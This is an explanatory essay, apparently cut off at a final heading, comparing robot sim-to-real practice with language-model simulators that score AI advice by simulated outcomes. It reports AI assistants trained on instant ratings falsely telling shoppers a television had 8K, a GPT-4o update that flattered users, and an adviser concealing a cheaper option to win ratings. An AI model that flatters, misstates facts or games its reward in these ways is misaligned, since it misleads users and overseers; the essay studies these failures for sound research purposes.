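# What robotics teaches about trusting language-model simulators that judge advice

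## What is a text-based outcome simulator, and why compare it with a robot simulator?

An outcome simulator is a language model that writes out what would happen after a person receives a piece of advice, so that a judge can score the advice by its consequences. Developers can use the simulated consequences to test or train an AI assistant. Roboticists have similarly trained and tested robots in simulated worlds for decades, and they have learned a good deal about why behaviour that works in simulation fails in the real world. Their experience is an obvious source of methods and warnings, although a person's life after a piece of advice differs in important ways from a robot's next step.

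A television purchase shows what such a simulator is for. A shopper needs 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three televisions has it. The chatbot says that options A and C both do. The shopper rates the chat highly and buys one of them, but it arrives without 8K because none of the three had it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *RLHS* that a chatbot they trained on ratings collected straight after the chat gave this false answer. A second chatbot, which they trained on ratings collected after the purchase, told the shopper that no option met the requirement.

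### Why instant ratings reward pleasing forecasts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. For a chatbot, the action is a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, rates its replies, and updates the model to make higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ratings start with people, who typically compare two replies and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, often learns to predict those picks and then rates replies at scale.

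At the end of a chat about televisions, the shopper has not yet seen the television, so the rating is a forecast based largely on what the chatbot has just written. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value of the advice, meaning the benefit a person expects given their own picture of the future. The hindsight value is the benefit the person has actually received by the time of the rating. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving good advice or by making the shopper too hopeful, and the second is often easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes for it.

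OpenAI ran into a version of the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw the update three days later. The update included several other changes, and OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem, so the episode is weaker evidence against instant ratings than a controlled comparison would be. Still, in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which sycophancy,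 the habit of telling people what they want to hear, grew stronger after RLHF. The suspected cause in those studies is raters' preference for agreeable answers.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until the real or simulated outcome is known. A rating given at that point is called hindsight feedback. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice is costly and ethically awkward, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes.

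1. The adviser, meaning the AI assistant in training, chats with a simulated customer. The customer is a second language model whose prompt contains a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. The simulated customer decides whether to buy option A, B or C or to buy nothing. The model reasons in writing first, and the program then reads the choice from the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters.
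3. The simulated customer learns the outcome. Under "partial hindsight" this is a limited set of facts, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement. Under "oracle hindsight" it is the full set.
4. The simulated customer, having dealt with the chatbots of two different shops, picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
5. The adviser trains on these picks. Liang and colleagues tried an online method (PPO), in which the adviser keeps generating new replies and a reward model scores them, and an offline method (DPO), which adjusts the adviser directly on the stored pairs.

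The advisers were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both far weaker than the assistants people use today. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and served as the world model, which predicts what happens next. It produced 11,000 comparisons for each adviser, and 10,000 of them were used for training. For the RLHF baseline, preferences came from the same simulated customer before the outcome was revealed, so the "human feedback" in that baseline also came from a language model.

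The experiments cover three settings: a marketplace for goods such as televisions and refrigerators, restaurant recommendations, and advice on online courses. In all three, each option has a price and eight attributes, and a generator describes each attribute as present, absent or unspecified. That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible profiles per category. The chatbot sees the profile, and the customer has to ask the chatbot about it.

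In the marketplace, Liang and colleagues measured what they call true utility. A customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item without the required feature. If the item has the feature, the customer scores 1 when price does not matter. When price does matter, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

With Llama-2-7B and online training, instant ratings raised the average satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. Partial hindsight gave a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a true utility of 0.18. The pattern was the same but milder with offline training, where utility was −0.51 with instant ratings and 0.18 with partial hindsight. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the adviser's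 own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulates outcomes less accurately, utility under online training was still positive, at 0.12.

### Two hundred real shoppers

Those figures all come from simulated customers, so Liang and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over to 200 people recruited online. Each person got one shopping task and one requirement. For each of the ten tasks, ten people used the RLHF adviser and ten used the RLHS adviser, both built on Llama-3-8B with offline training. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and read replies the adviser had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

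| Measure | RLHF adviser | RLHS adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on instant ratings, because the two advisers barely differ on it. The first rating had no detectable correlation with true utility for the RLHF adviser (p = 0.47) but a clear one for the RLHS adviser (p = 0.0005).

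The study had 200 participants, which is a reasonable number, but they saw prepared replies to only ten tasks. The RLHF adviser's hallucination rate across those tasks was 80%, against 0% for the RLHS adviser, so much of the difference in the table probably depends on whether a small number of prepared replies were true. The study is good evidence that hindsight training made this adviser more honest about product features, but weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

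Some evidence suggests that the effect reaches beyond shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before either kind of training, 0.50 after RLHF and 0.58 after RLHS. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the same RLHF-trained models on additional benchmarks and found more evidence that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth.

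### The hidden table of features

The experiments had a ground truth, a real outcome to check the simulated one against. Once the simulated customer had chosen an item, the system looked up in a hidden table whether it had the required feature and supplied that fact. The utility formula uses the same table. The language model had to make up the customer's choice and reaction, but not whether the television had 8K.

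Liang and colleagues checked the language model's simulated choices against people's. They had 30 people evaluate each of ten tasks from the training set. The model preferred the same shop as the human majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is some support for using the model to simulate shoppers with one stated requirement and four possible choices, but little evidence of how well it would simulate someone deciding whether to leave a job.

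Even with an answer key, the scoring left a loophole. In one task the customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The adviser trained with partial hindsight mentioned only option A, and the customer bought it. The formula scores that purchase at 770/950, or about 0.81, which is fairly high although the customer overpaid by $180. Partial hindsight does not cover items the customer didn't buy, so the customer's feedback would not have revealed the omission. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case and warn that such training might still encourage an adviser to conceal prices.

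A television's main defect also shows up almost at once, while the defects of much advice take longer to appear. The theory behind RLHS bounds the error this delay can cause. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of what follows the advice, and a discount factor γ makes each later step count for less. The comparison between two advisers can then be wrong by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 2.2 after 20 steps and about 0.09 after 50. So the evaluator has to see enough steps to cover most of the consequences, and if nobody can wait for them, a simulator has to write every step. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight still helps when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, but their experiments did not test this on open-ended consequences.

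*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further in that direction. The researchers had six AI agents, including ChatGPT and Gemini, act as therapists for 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. Over 369 sessions, their system tracked states such as hopelessness on five-point scales. A language model also wrote what happened to the patient in the week after a session, including adverse events. This is an outcome simulator in the full sense, and it has no table behind it. Because the patients are fictional, there is no record of a real week. Steenstra and colleagues note that even for human actors who play patients in clinical training, no study has shown that the role-play can predict harm from treatment.

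An outcome simulator for advice could also work with numbers instead of prose. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for financial advice and sent versions of them to GPT-5.2. They then used an economic model of wages, job loss, asset returns, taxes and death to compute the advice's consequences over a lifetime. They calibrated the model to historical US data, so a critic can dispute its settings one by one, which is hard to do with a prose account of an imagined life. However, the model covers only saving, spending and investing, and it assumes that people follow the advice, whereas RLHS also simulates the person's decision.

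### What a robot simulator does

A robot simulator is a program that computes what a robot and its surroundings will do next. It takes the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's parts, and a command to the motors. It returns the next state and what the robot's sensors would register there. The calculation is based on physics, with many simplifications to keep it fast.

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its commands. It is usually a trained model that turns sensor readings into commands. An adviser has a policy in the same sense, which turns a conversation into a reply. To train a robot's policy, engineers let it act in the simulator, score the result with a reward, adjust the policy and repeat. Then they load it into a physical robot. Sim-to-real transfer means using a policy in the real world after training or choosing it in simulation.

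Researchers train robots in simulation for practical reasons. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists safety, cost, speed and the ability to repeat an experiment exactly. Modern simulators run thousands of virtual robots at once. Policies trained in simulation have walked four-legged robots over rough terrain and flown racing drones faster than human champions.

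No simulator is perfect, however, and training makes the imperfections matter more, because a policy can earn a high score by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases that exist only in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such a policy can endanger a real robot and anyone near it. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap.

### The two simulators side by side

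Aljalbout et al. and Liang et al. both write their problems as partially observable Markov decision processes. Such a process has a state of the world that the decision-maker sees only in part, a set of possible actions, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward. The robot's state consists mostly of quantities that an engineer could measure, while the state for a person taking advice includes beliefs, preferences and perhaps mood, which no instrument can measure directly.

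| | Robot simulator | Outcome simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The state of the robot and its surroundings; a motor command | A description of a person and their situation; a piece of advice |
| Puts out | The next state and sensor readings, a fraction of a second later | A written account of what the person does and what follows, over days or years |
| Source of the score | A formula, such as distance walked or task completed | A rating of the written account, often from another language model |
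| Cost of an error | A fall, a broken part or an injury, usually visible at once | A person acts on bad advice; the harm may come late, and nobody may trace it to the advice |

The last row shows the most worrying difference. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for language models optimized for well-being, observes that the well-being outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe at scale. Training therefore relies on immediate substitutes such as engagement. An outcome simulator is meant to provide a quick estimate of the late outcome instead. But if the estimate is wrong, detecting the error requires the same late, scattered evidence that the simulator was meant to replace.

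Simulated people already supply training rewards. Most of them are user simulators, which imitate how a user talks and reacts but don't predict what later happens to the user. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulated users that rate the assistant at every turn. These simulated users worked as well as a separate judge model as a source of reward, and they cut the computation for reinforcement learning by more than half. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a policy on simulated user engagement. The policy earned the highest reward inside the learned simulator, which the paper describes as a useful proxy and not an oracle. A roboticist would want to see that result repeated with real users before trusting it.

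Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term "sim2real gap" from robotics in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people do the same customer-service tasks as 31 simulated users and scored how closely each simulator resembled the people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. These simulators again imitated users, not outcomes, but the study shows that how closely a simulator matches reality can also be measured when the simulation is made of text.

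We can also ask what happened when people tried three robotics practices on text. The first is measuring transfer, which means running cases both in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. The second is domain randomization, which means training or testing across many varied versions of a simulator, in the hope that reality falls within their range. The third is system identification, which means estimating a simulator's settings from measurements of the real system. It is also an open question whether a simulator that is good enough to compare two advisers is good enough to train one, because policies readily exploit a simulator's errors. All three practices need real-world measurements at some point. A robot's failures can be measured as they happen, but we usually have no measurement of what happened to a person who took some advice three years ago.

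## Why do robots trained in simulation fail in the real world?

A robot trained in simulation fails in the real world when its policy depends on something that is true only in the simulator. Researchers who used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers met this problem early. They tested thousands of candidate controllers, kept the better ones and varied them. This takes far too long on a physical robot, so they wanted to do most of the testing in simulation. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He argued that real sensing and movement are very hard to simulate, and that a sensor gives at best a fuzzy approximation of what it is supposed to measure.

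Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether behaviour evolved in a careful simulation would transfer to a real robot. They built the simulation from measurements of a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared sensors, and used it to evolve small neural networks to avoid obstacles or steer towards a lamp. For each task, they set the random noise in the simulated sensors and motors to zero, to the level measured on the real robot, or to twice that level. They then ran the evolved networks on the Khepera and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Measured noise gave the best averages, 8.0 for obstacles and 7.8 for the lamp, compared with 6.2 and 5.6 without noise and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise. The researchers gave the scores themselves and each average covered only five networks, so the exact figures mean little.

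Some controllers failed because the noise in the simulation differed from the noise on the real robot. One network, evolved without noise, circled its simulated arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and, because the network was blind on one side, hit things. Another network evolved with twice the real robot's noise and came to depend on it. When the robot faced the lamp, two of its light sensors were barely lit, and in simulation the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough to drive the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, and it jittered from side to side. Engineers usually added noise to each sensor independently, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that the errors of some real sensors were strongly correlated. Controllers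 transferred better when she added that correlation to the simulation.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as a property of the simulator. Its two main parts are the dynamics gap, which concerns what happens next, and the perception gap, which concerns what the sensors register:

G_dyn = E₍s,a₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = Eₛ [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

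Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the command to the motors. T(· | s, a) is the probability of each possible next state, given that state and command, and O(· | s) is the probability of each possible sensor reading in state s. The labels "sim" and "real" mark the simulated and real versions. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over states and commands that occur in reality. The dynamics gap measures how differently things go, on average, when the simulated and real robots start from the same situation and receive the same command.

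The performance gap is a property of one policy in one simulator:

G_perf = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The letter π stands for the policy, and J(π) is its expected total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A gripper that picks up 90% of parts in simulation and 60% in the factory has a performance gap of 30 points. Another policy trained in the same simulator may have almost no gap. A small gap doesn't mean the robot works well, because a gripper that drops every part in both places has a gap of zero.

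An adviser also has a performance gap, which is the difference between the average score its advice gets from simulated outcomes and the average score it would get from real ones.

### Where the errors come from

The errors that are hardest to fix come from simulators whose equations misdescribe the physics. Engineers usually simulate a robot arm as perfectly rigid, but a real arm bends and vibrates under load. Contact between objects is even harder to simulate, because real surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate. To keep the calculation smooth, the widely used simulator MuJoCo allows objects to overlap slightly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that such a soft contact model can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. According to *ConCent* (2026), both estimating the physical parameters and varying them have fundamental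 limits when the simulated pattern of contacts is inaccurate.

A simulator with the right equations can still use the wrong values in them. When a robot pushes a block across a table, the resistance may come from a heavy block, a rough surface or both, and the engineer can't tell which from the push alone. A policy trained with the wrong values may push the block too far or not far enough.

Sensors and motors add their own errors. Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, often return nothing for shiny surfaces, while simulated ones usually return a clean distance everywhere. Simulated motors typically produce the requested force at once, but real motors lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's software may filter the command. As a result, a fast movement that was smooth in simulation can become jerky or unstable on the real robot.

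Engineers leave some effects out of simulators altogether, such as joint wear, motor heating, and the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Because of that voltage drop, a legged robot may lack the force for a jump it made easily in simulation.

Aljalbout and colleagues also list simulated people as a cause of failure. Engineers usually give them fixed patterns of movement and a few simple reactions, which a policy can learn to exploit. For example, a delivery robot trained among pedestrians who always step aside might never learn to give way. This is one short entry among many in the robotics survey, but it matters more for an outcome simulator, which mostly has to predict what people do.

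### When simulated success is not real success

Even if a simulator's physics were perfect, a robot trained in it could still fail because the simulator's test for success was wrong. *Physical AI* calls this the objective gap. For example, a program might count a peg as inserted once it reaches the right depth. The robot learns to push the peg that far, but in a real fixture the peg would not hold. The remedy is to compare the successes the program records with physical outcomes and rewrite the test where they disagree.

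*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also warns that after moving from simulation to the real world, a robot may still put objects in the right place while pressing harder than its force limit allows, and its success rate would not show the violation.

With an outcome simulator, the judge who reads the written account serves as the success test. Even if the account is accurate in every detail, the judge could still reward the wrong thing, such as how reassured the person felt a week later.

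### Wrong models that produce good controllers

A more accurate simulator often produces a better robot, but a small reality gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, showed that a controller evolved in simulation can work on a real robot even if the simulation leaves out part of the environment. He wanted a Khepera robot to drive up a T-shaped maze, detect which side a lamp shone from, and turn to that side at the junction. His simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. The simulated robot drove down one corridor, then the program turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of another. Near where the junction would have been, the simulated sensors returned high, low or random values, in a way that changed from trial to trial, so a controller that relied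 on them could not succeed consistently. Jakobi also slightly varied the parts he had modelled, such as the response of the wheels. The evolved controller then completed the task in all 60 trials on the real robot, in corridors of three widths.

Jakobi argues that a controller will transfer to reality if it relies only on features of the simulation that have a real counterpart and tolerates errors in how the programmer modelled them. His approach resembles the later technique of domain randomization. It requires someone to know which features to trust. Jakobi could list them for a maze: how the wheels respond, how the infrared sensors register a straight wall, and how the light sensors register a lamp. Nobody has such a list for simulating a person who is deciding whether to leave a job.

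In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues showed that a small dynamics gap is not sufficient either. They studied programs that learn to predict the next state and then use those predictions to plan. Engineers normally train the predictive model to give high probability to observed next states, which amounts to shrinking the dynamics gap. With one such model, a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart earned a reward of 176. The researchers then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98 while measured accuracy rose slightly. The planned commands looked much the same as before, except around one moment. The dynamics gap is an average, so an error confined to one decisive moment barely changes it.

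This attack was deliberate, so it proves that such models exist but not that ordinary training often produces them. Lambert and colleagues therefore compared 1,000 normally trained models of the cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the full range of states.

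Under the heading "Wrong Models, Better Controllers", Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that it can help to fit a model to the task instead of to the physics. They cite Lambert's group, who gave more weight in training to states near the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path beforehand. In *Bayesian Optimisation for Robust Model Predictive Control under Model Parameter Uncertainty* (2022), which they also cite, Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos chose physical parameters, such as the mass of a pendulum, by the reward the controller earned with them. The chosen values may be far from the true ones, yet the controllers earned more reward and were more stable.

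Both groups ran their experiments on simulated tasks, using one simulation to stand in for reality, so their results are better evidence for the principle than for what would happen on hardware. A model fitted to one task may also be of little use on others. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that such narrow fitting is often tolerable while the task stays the same but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. By the same reasoning, an outcome simulator could be wrong about much of a person's life and still pick the better of two pieces of advice, provided it is right about whatever makes one better than the other. Anyone using it on a new kind of advice would have to check it again.

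### How small errors grow

Each command a robot carries out affects the situation in which it chooses the next. If one command is slightly wrong, the robot may end up in a situation its training never covered, choose a worse command there, and move further off course.

*Physical AI* restates a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell on how mistakes add up in policies trained to imitate an expert. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet, and the loss at each step is at most 1. After a mistake, the policy may do badly for all the remaining steps. Over a task of T steps, its extra loss compared with the expert can therefore reach the order of T²ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that is about 1 for a task of 100 steps and about 100 for a task of 1,000 steps.

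The extra cost can grow more slowly if the expert also labels the right action in the situations the learner reaches. It is then of order uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small when mistakes are easy to repair, as when a robot misses a cup, since it can often reach again. It may be larger when a person resigns on bad advice, because they may not get the job back.

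Simulators that learn from data accumulate errors in a similar way. Engineers typically train them to predict one step ahead, then run them for many steps on their own predictions. An outcome simulator that writes a year of someone's life week by week also builds each week on the ones it has already made up. This complicates the argument for long simulations in the theory behind RLHS, because a longer simulation covers more of the consequences but can also accumulate more errors.

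### The six-step recipe

Aljalbout and colleagues condense current practice into six steps:

1. Design a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task.
2. Reduce each part of the reality gap as far as possible.
3. Design training methods that can overcome the gap that remains.
4. Train the policy in simulation, ideally on many simulated robots at once.
5. Evaluate it in the real environment.
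6. Adjust the simulation to the real results and train again.

Engineers can narrow the gap between the simulation and the real system by using system identification, training a neural network to correct the simulator's remaining errors, or changing the robot itself. A robot that uses depth readings instead of colour images avoids much of the trouble with simulated light and texture, and one that moves slowly is less sensitive to delays and errors in the model.

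To overcome the gap, engineers accept that the simulator is wrong and train a policy that can cope with its errors. They may use domain randomization, or train the policy to infer current conditions, such as an unexpectedly heavy load, from the robot's recent movements and adjust to them. They may also mix real data into the training or penalize abrupt commands.

*Physical AI* gives an example of the whole loop. A fleet of robots opens drawers in office kitchens, and at one site the drawers keep sticking although the approach and grip look correct. The engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the drawer opens easily. Since the simulated approach matches the real one, they suspect the drawer. Test pulls with a force sensor reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. They add both to the simulation, fit their settings to the measurements, retrain the policy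 on variations around those settings, and test it on drawers not used for the repair.

The engineers could find the missing damper because they could pull the real drawer again. Developers who train robots in simulation usually use some real data too. Even when they describe transfer as "zero-shot", which usually means without further training on the real robot, they may have used real measurements to set parameters, rebuild scenes or choose the final version of the policy.

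### What transfers in 2026, and what still fails

Walking is the clearest success in moving from simulation to the real world. Policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely control real legged robots without further training. To achieve this, engineers vary the simulated physics and use motor models learned from measurements.

Simulation also helps a great deal in training robots to handle objects, especially where the result depends mainly on geometry, as in picking things up. *Physical AI* reports that a model pretrained only on 630,000 simulated trajectories matched one of the same design pretrained largely on real robot data. In another study, adding simulated data to real data improved performance on real robots by 38% on average. AI systems can now build some of these simulations. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes,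 then wrote control programs and tested them in those scenes. The programs completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also worked on real robot arms.

Results are more mixed for tasks that depend on continuous or precise contact. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports an unusually good case, using a flexible arm moved by tendons. Policies for grasping and for pressing a switch each succeeded in 73% of simulated episodes. On the real arm, grasping succeeded in 16 of 21 trials and switch-pressing in 18 of 23. With so few real trials, the true rates could easily be 15 percentage points lower, but there is no sign of a large drop. *Dex-X* (2026) found that a robot hand's pattern of fingertip forces largely carried over from simulation to reality, but the wrist strayed from its simulated path by an average of 2.83 cm. An error that size may not matter for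 grasping a bottle, but it would be far too large for fitting a plug into a socket.

In *SARI* (2026), the same method worked much better on some of five tasks than on others. The researchers combined simulated demonstrations of the approach to an object with real demonstrations of the contact. When the object was somewhere the real demonstrations had not covered, the robot succeeded in 81.25% of trials with a book and 75% with a button, but in only 43.75% with a tissue, 27.5% with a lamp and 25% with a drawer.

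Accurate shapes don't solve the problem either. On Video2World, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild a working simulation from a video of a task, GPT-6 Astra recovered the shapes of objects more accurately than any other agent. But the task succeeded in only 10.7% of its simulations, compared with 25.5% for the agent with the highest success rate and 58.8% when people helped with the reconstruction.

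## How can one measure whether a simulator predicts reality?

To check a simulator against reality, roboticists may compare simulated and real results for single movements, the scores of whole policies, or the ranking of several policies. Most of these checks use paired trials, which are cases run both in simulation and in reality. Roboticists can also use these trials to correct the simulator's average error, so even a biased simulator can contribute to a sound estimate.

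### Replaying recorded movements

The cheapest check needs no new trial. An engineer takes a recording of a real robot, sends the same commands to the simulated robot, and measures how far the two movements diverge. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result the offline replay error:

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

T is the number of time steps in the recording, s(t) is the robot's state at step t, and the double bars denote the distance between the two states. The simulated robot receives the recorded commands in order, whatever state it is in, so an early error can carry through the rest of the replay.

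Li, Hsu and colleagues used a version of this check to build SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). When they replayed a recording of a real arm picking up a Coke can, the simulated arm strayed from the path and missed the can. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that gave the lowest replay error, and the simulated arm picked up the can. The fitted settings had a replay error of 0.131, and two perturbed settings had errors of 0.267 and 0.432. The simulator got worse at ranking policies as the error rose. This result covers only three settings on one task, but it suggests that replay error is worth reducing.

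Replay error measures the simulator's accuracy only for the commands in the recording. A new policy may send quite different commands and reach states where nobody has checked the simulator.

For an outcome simulator, the recorded command would be a piece of advice and the recorded movement would be what happened next. A debt counsellor's files, for example, might show what each client was told and how much the client owed a year later. A developer could give the simulator the client's situation and the counsellor's advice, then compare its account of the following year with the file. There is no obvious way to measure how far apart two such accounts are, so the developer would have to choose facts to compare, such as the remaining debt.

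Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose half the clients in a certain position repay their debts, and nothing else in the files distinguishes them from the other half. A perfect simulator that writes one account per client would still disagree with the files half the time. A fairer test is to simulate each client many times and check whether about half of the clients with a simulated repayment rate of 50% actually repaid.

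### Correlating the scores of policies

Developers often want to know whether a policy that does better in simulation will also do better in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured this with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between policies' simulated and real scores:

SRCC = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

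Here xᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relation.

Kadian and colleagues put cardboard obstacles in a room in three arrangements and scanned each one into the Habitat simulator. They then tested nine navigation policies on the same routes in the room and in its digital copy, with 810 runs in total. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones take less than a minute.

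With essentially the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped when it touched something. Some policies had learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that a real robot could not cross.

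The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. For a score that rewards short routes as well as success, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same nine policies in the same room both to choose the settings and to measure the correlation. With only nine policies, the estimate is also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Zero motor noise worked best, which is odd because the noise model came from measurements of robot movements. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the model did not match conditions in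 their room.

### Five advisers with a correlation of 0.95

Suppose a developer tests five advisers on simulated people and on real people. An adviser's score in each test is the share of people for whom its advice turned out well.

| Adviser | Simulated score | Real score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
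| E | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The simulator overrates the advisers by 0.22 on average and puts C and D in the wrong order, even though the correlation is high, at about 0.95. Adding the same amount to every simulated score leaves the correlation unchanged, so it can't detect the overrating. A developer who launches every adviser with a simulated score above 0.75 would launch three, although the best of them helps only 63% of real people. User simulators can inflate results in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that AI agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

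Five advisers are also too few to establish a high correlation. By the same approximation as before, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to nearly 1, and that interval assumes the real scores are exact. If each score came from 100 people, its standard error would be about 0.05, and the difference between the worst adviser and the best would be less than two standard errors. Measuring this correlation properly therefore takes many advisers, each with many real outcomes. Liang and colleagues tested only two advisers on real shoppers, which is too few because two points with different scores always give a correlation of 1 or −1.

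### Checking the order

A developer who only has to choose the best adviser can live with scores that are all too high, provided the order is right. Spearman's rank correlation measures the order by replacing each score with its rank:

ρ_S = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

N is the number of policies, and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9 for the five advisers. It would still be 0.9 if C and D were the only pair in the wrong order but their real scores were 0.30 apart, although the mistake would be much more serious.

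Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weighs each mistake by its real cost:

V(i, j) = |yᵢ − yⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

The MMRV is the average, across policies, of the worst mistake involving each policy, so lower is better. C and D each have a worst mistake of 0.01 and the other three advisers have none, so the MMRV is 0.02/5 = 0.004. Robotics papers now often report the MMRV alongside the Pearson correlation, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does.

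SIMPLER did well on both measures. Li and colleagues tested six policies on three kinds of task, both on a real Google robot and in simulation. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV averaged 0.056. They also ranked the policies by how well they predicted recorded human demonstrations, which needs no simulator. That method gave a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

The researchers also used the simulator to find a weakness before anyone had seen it on the real robot. One policy, Octo-Base, was very sensitive to the simulated arm's colour and texture, while another, RT-1-X, was less so. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, they found the same difference.

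### Newer policies, lower correlations

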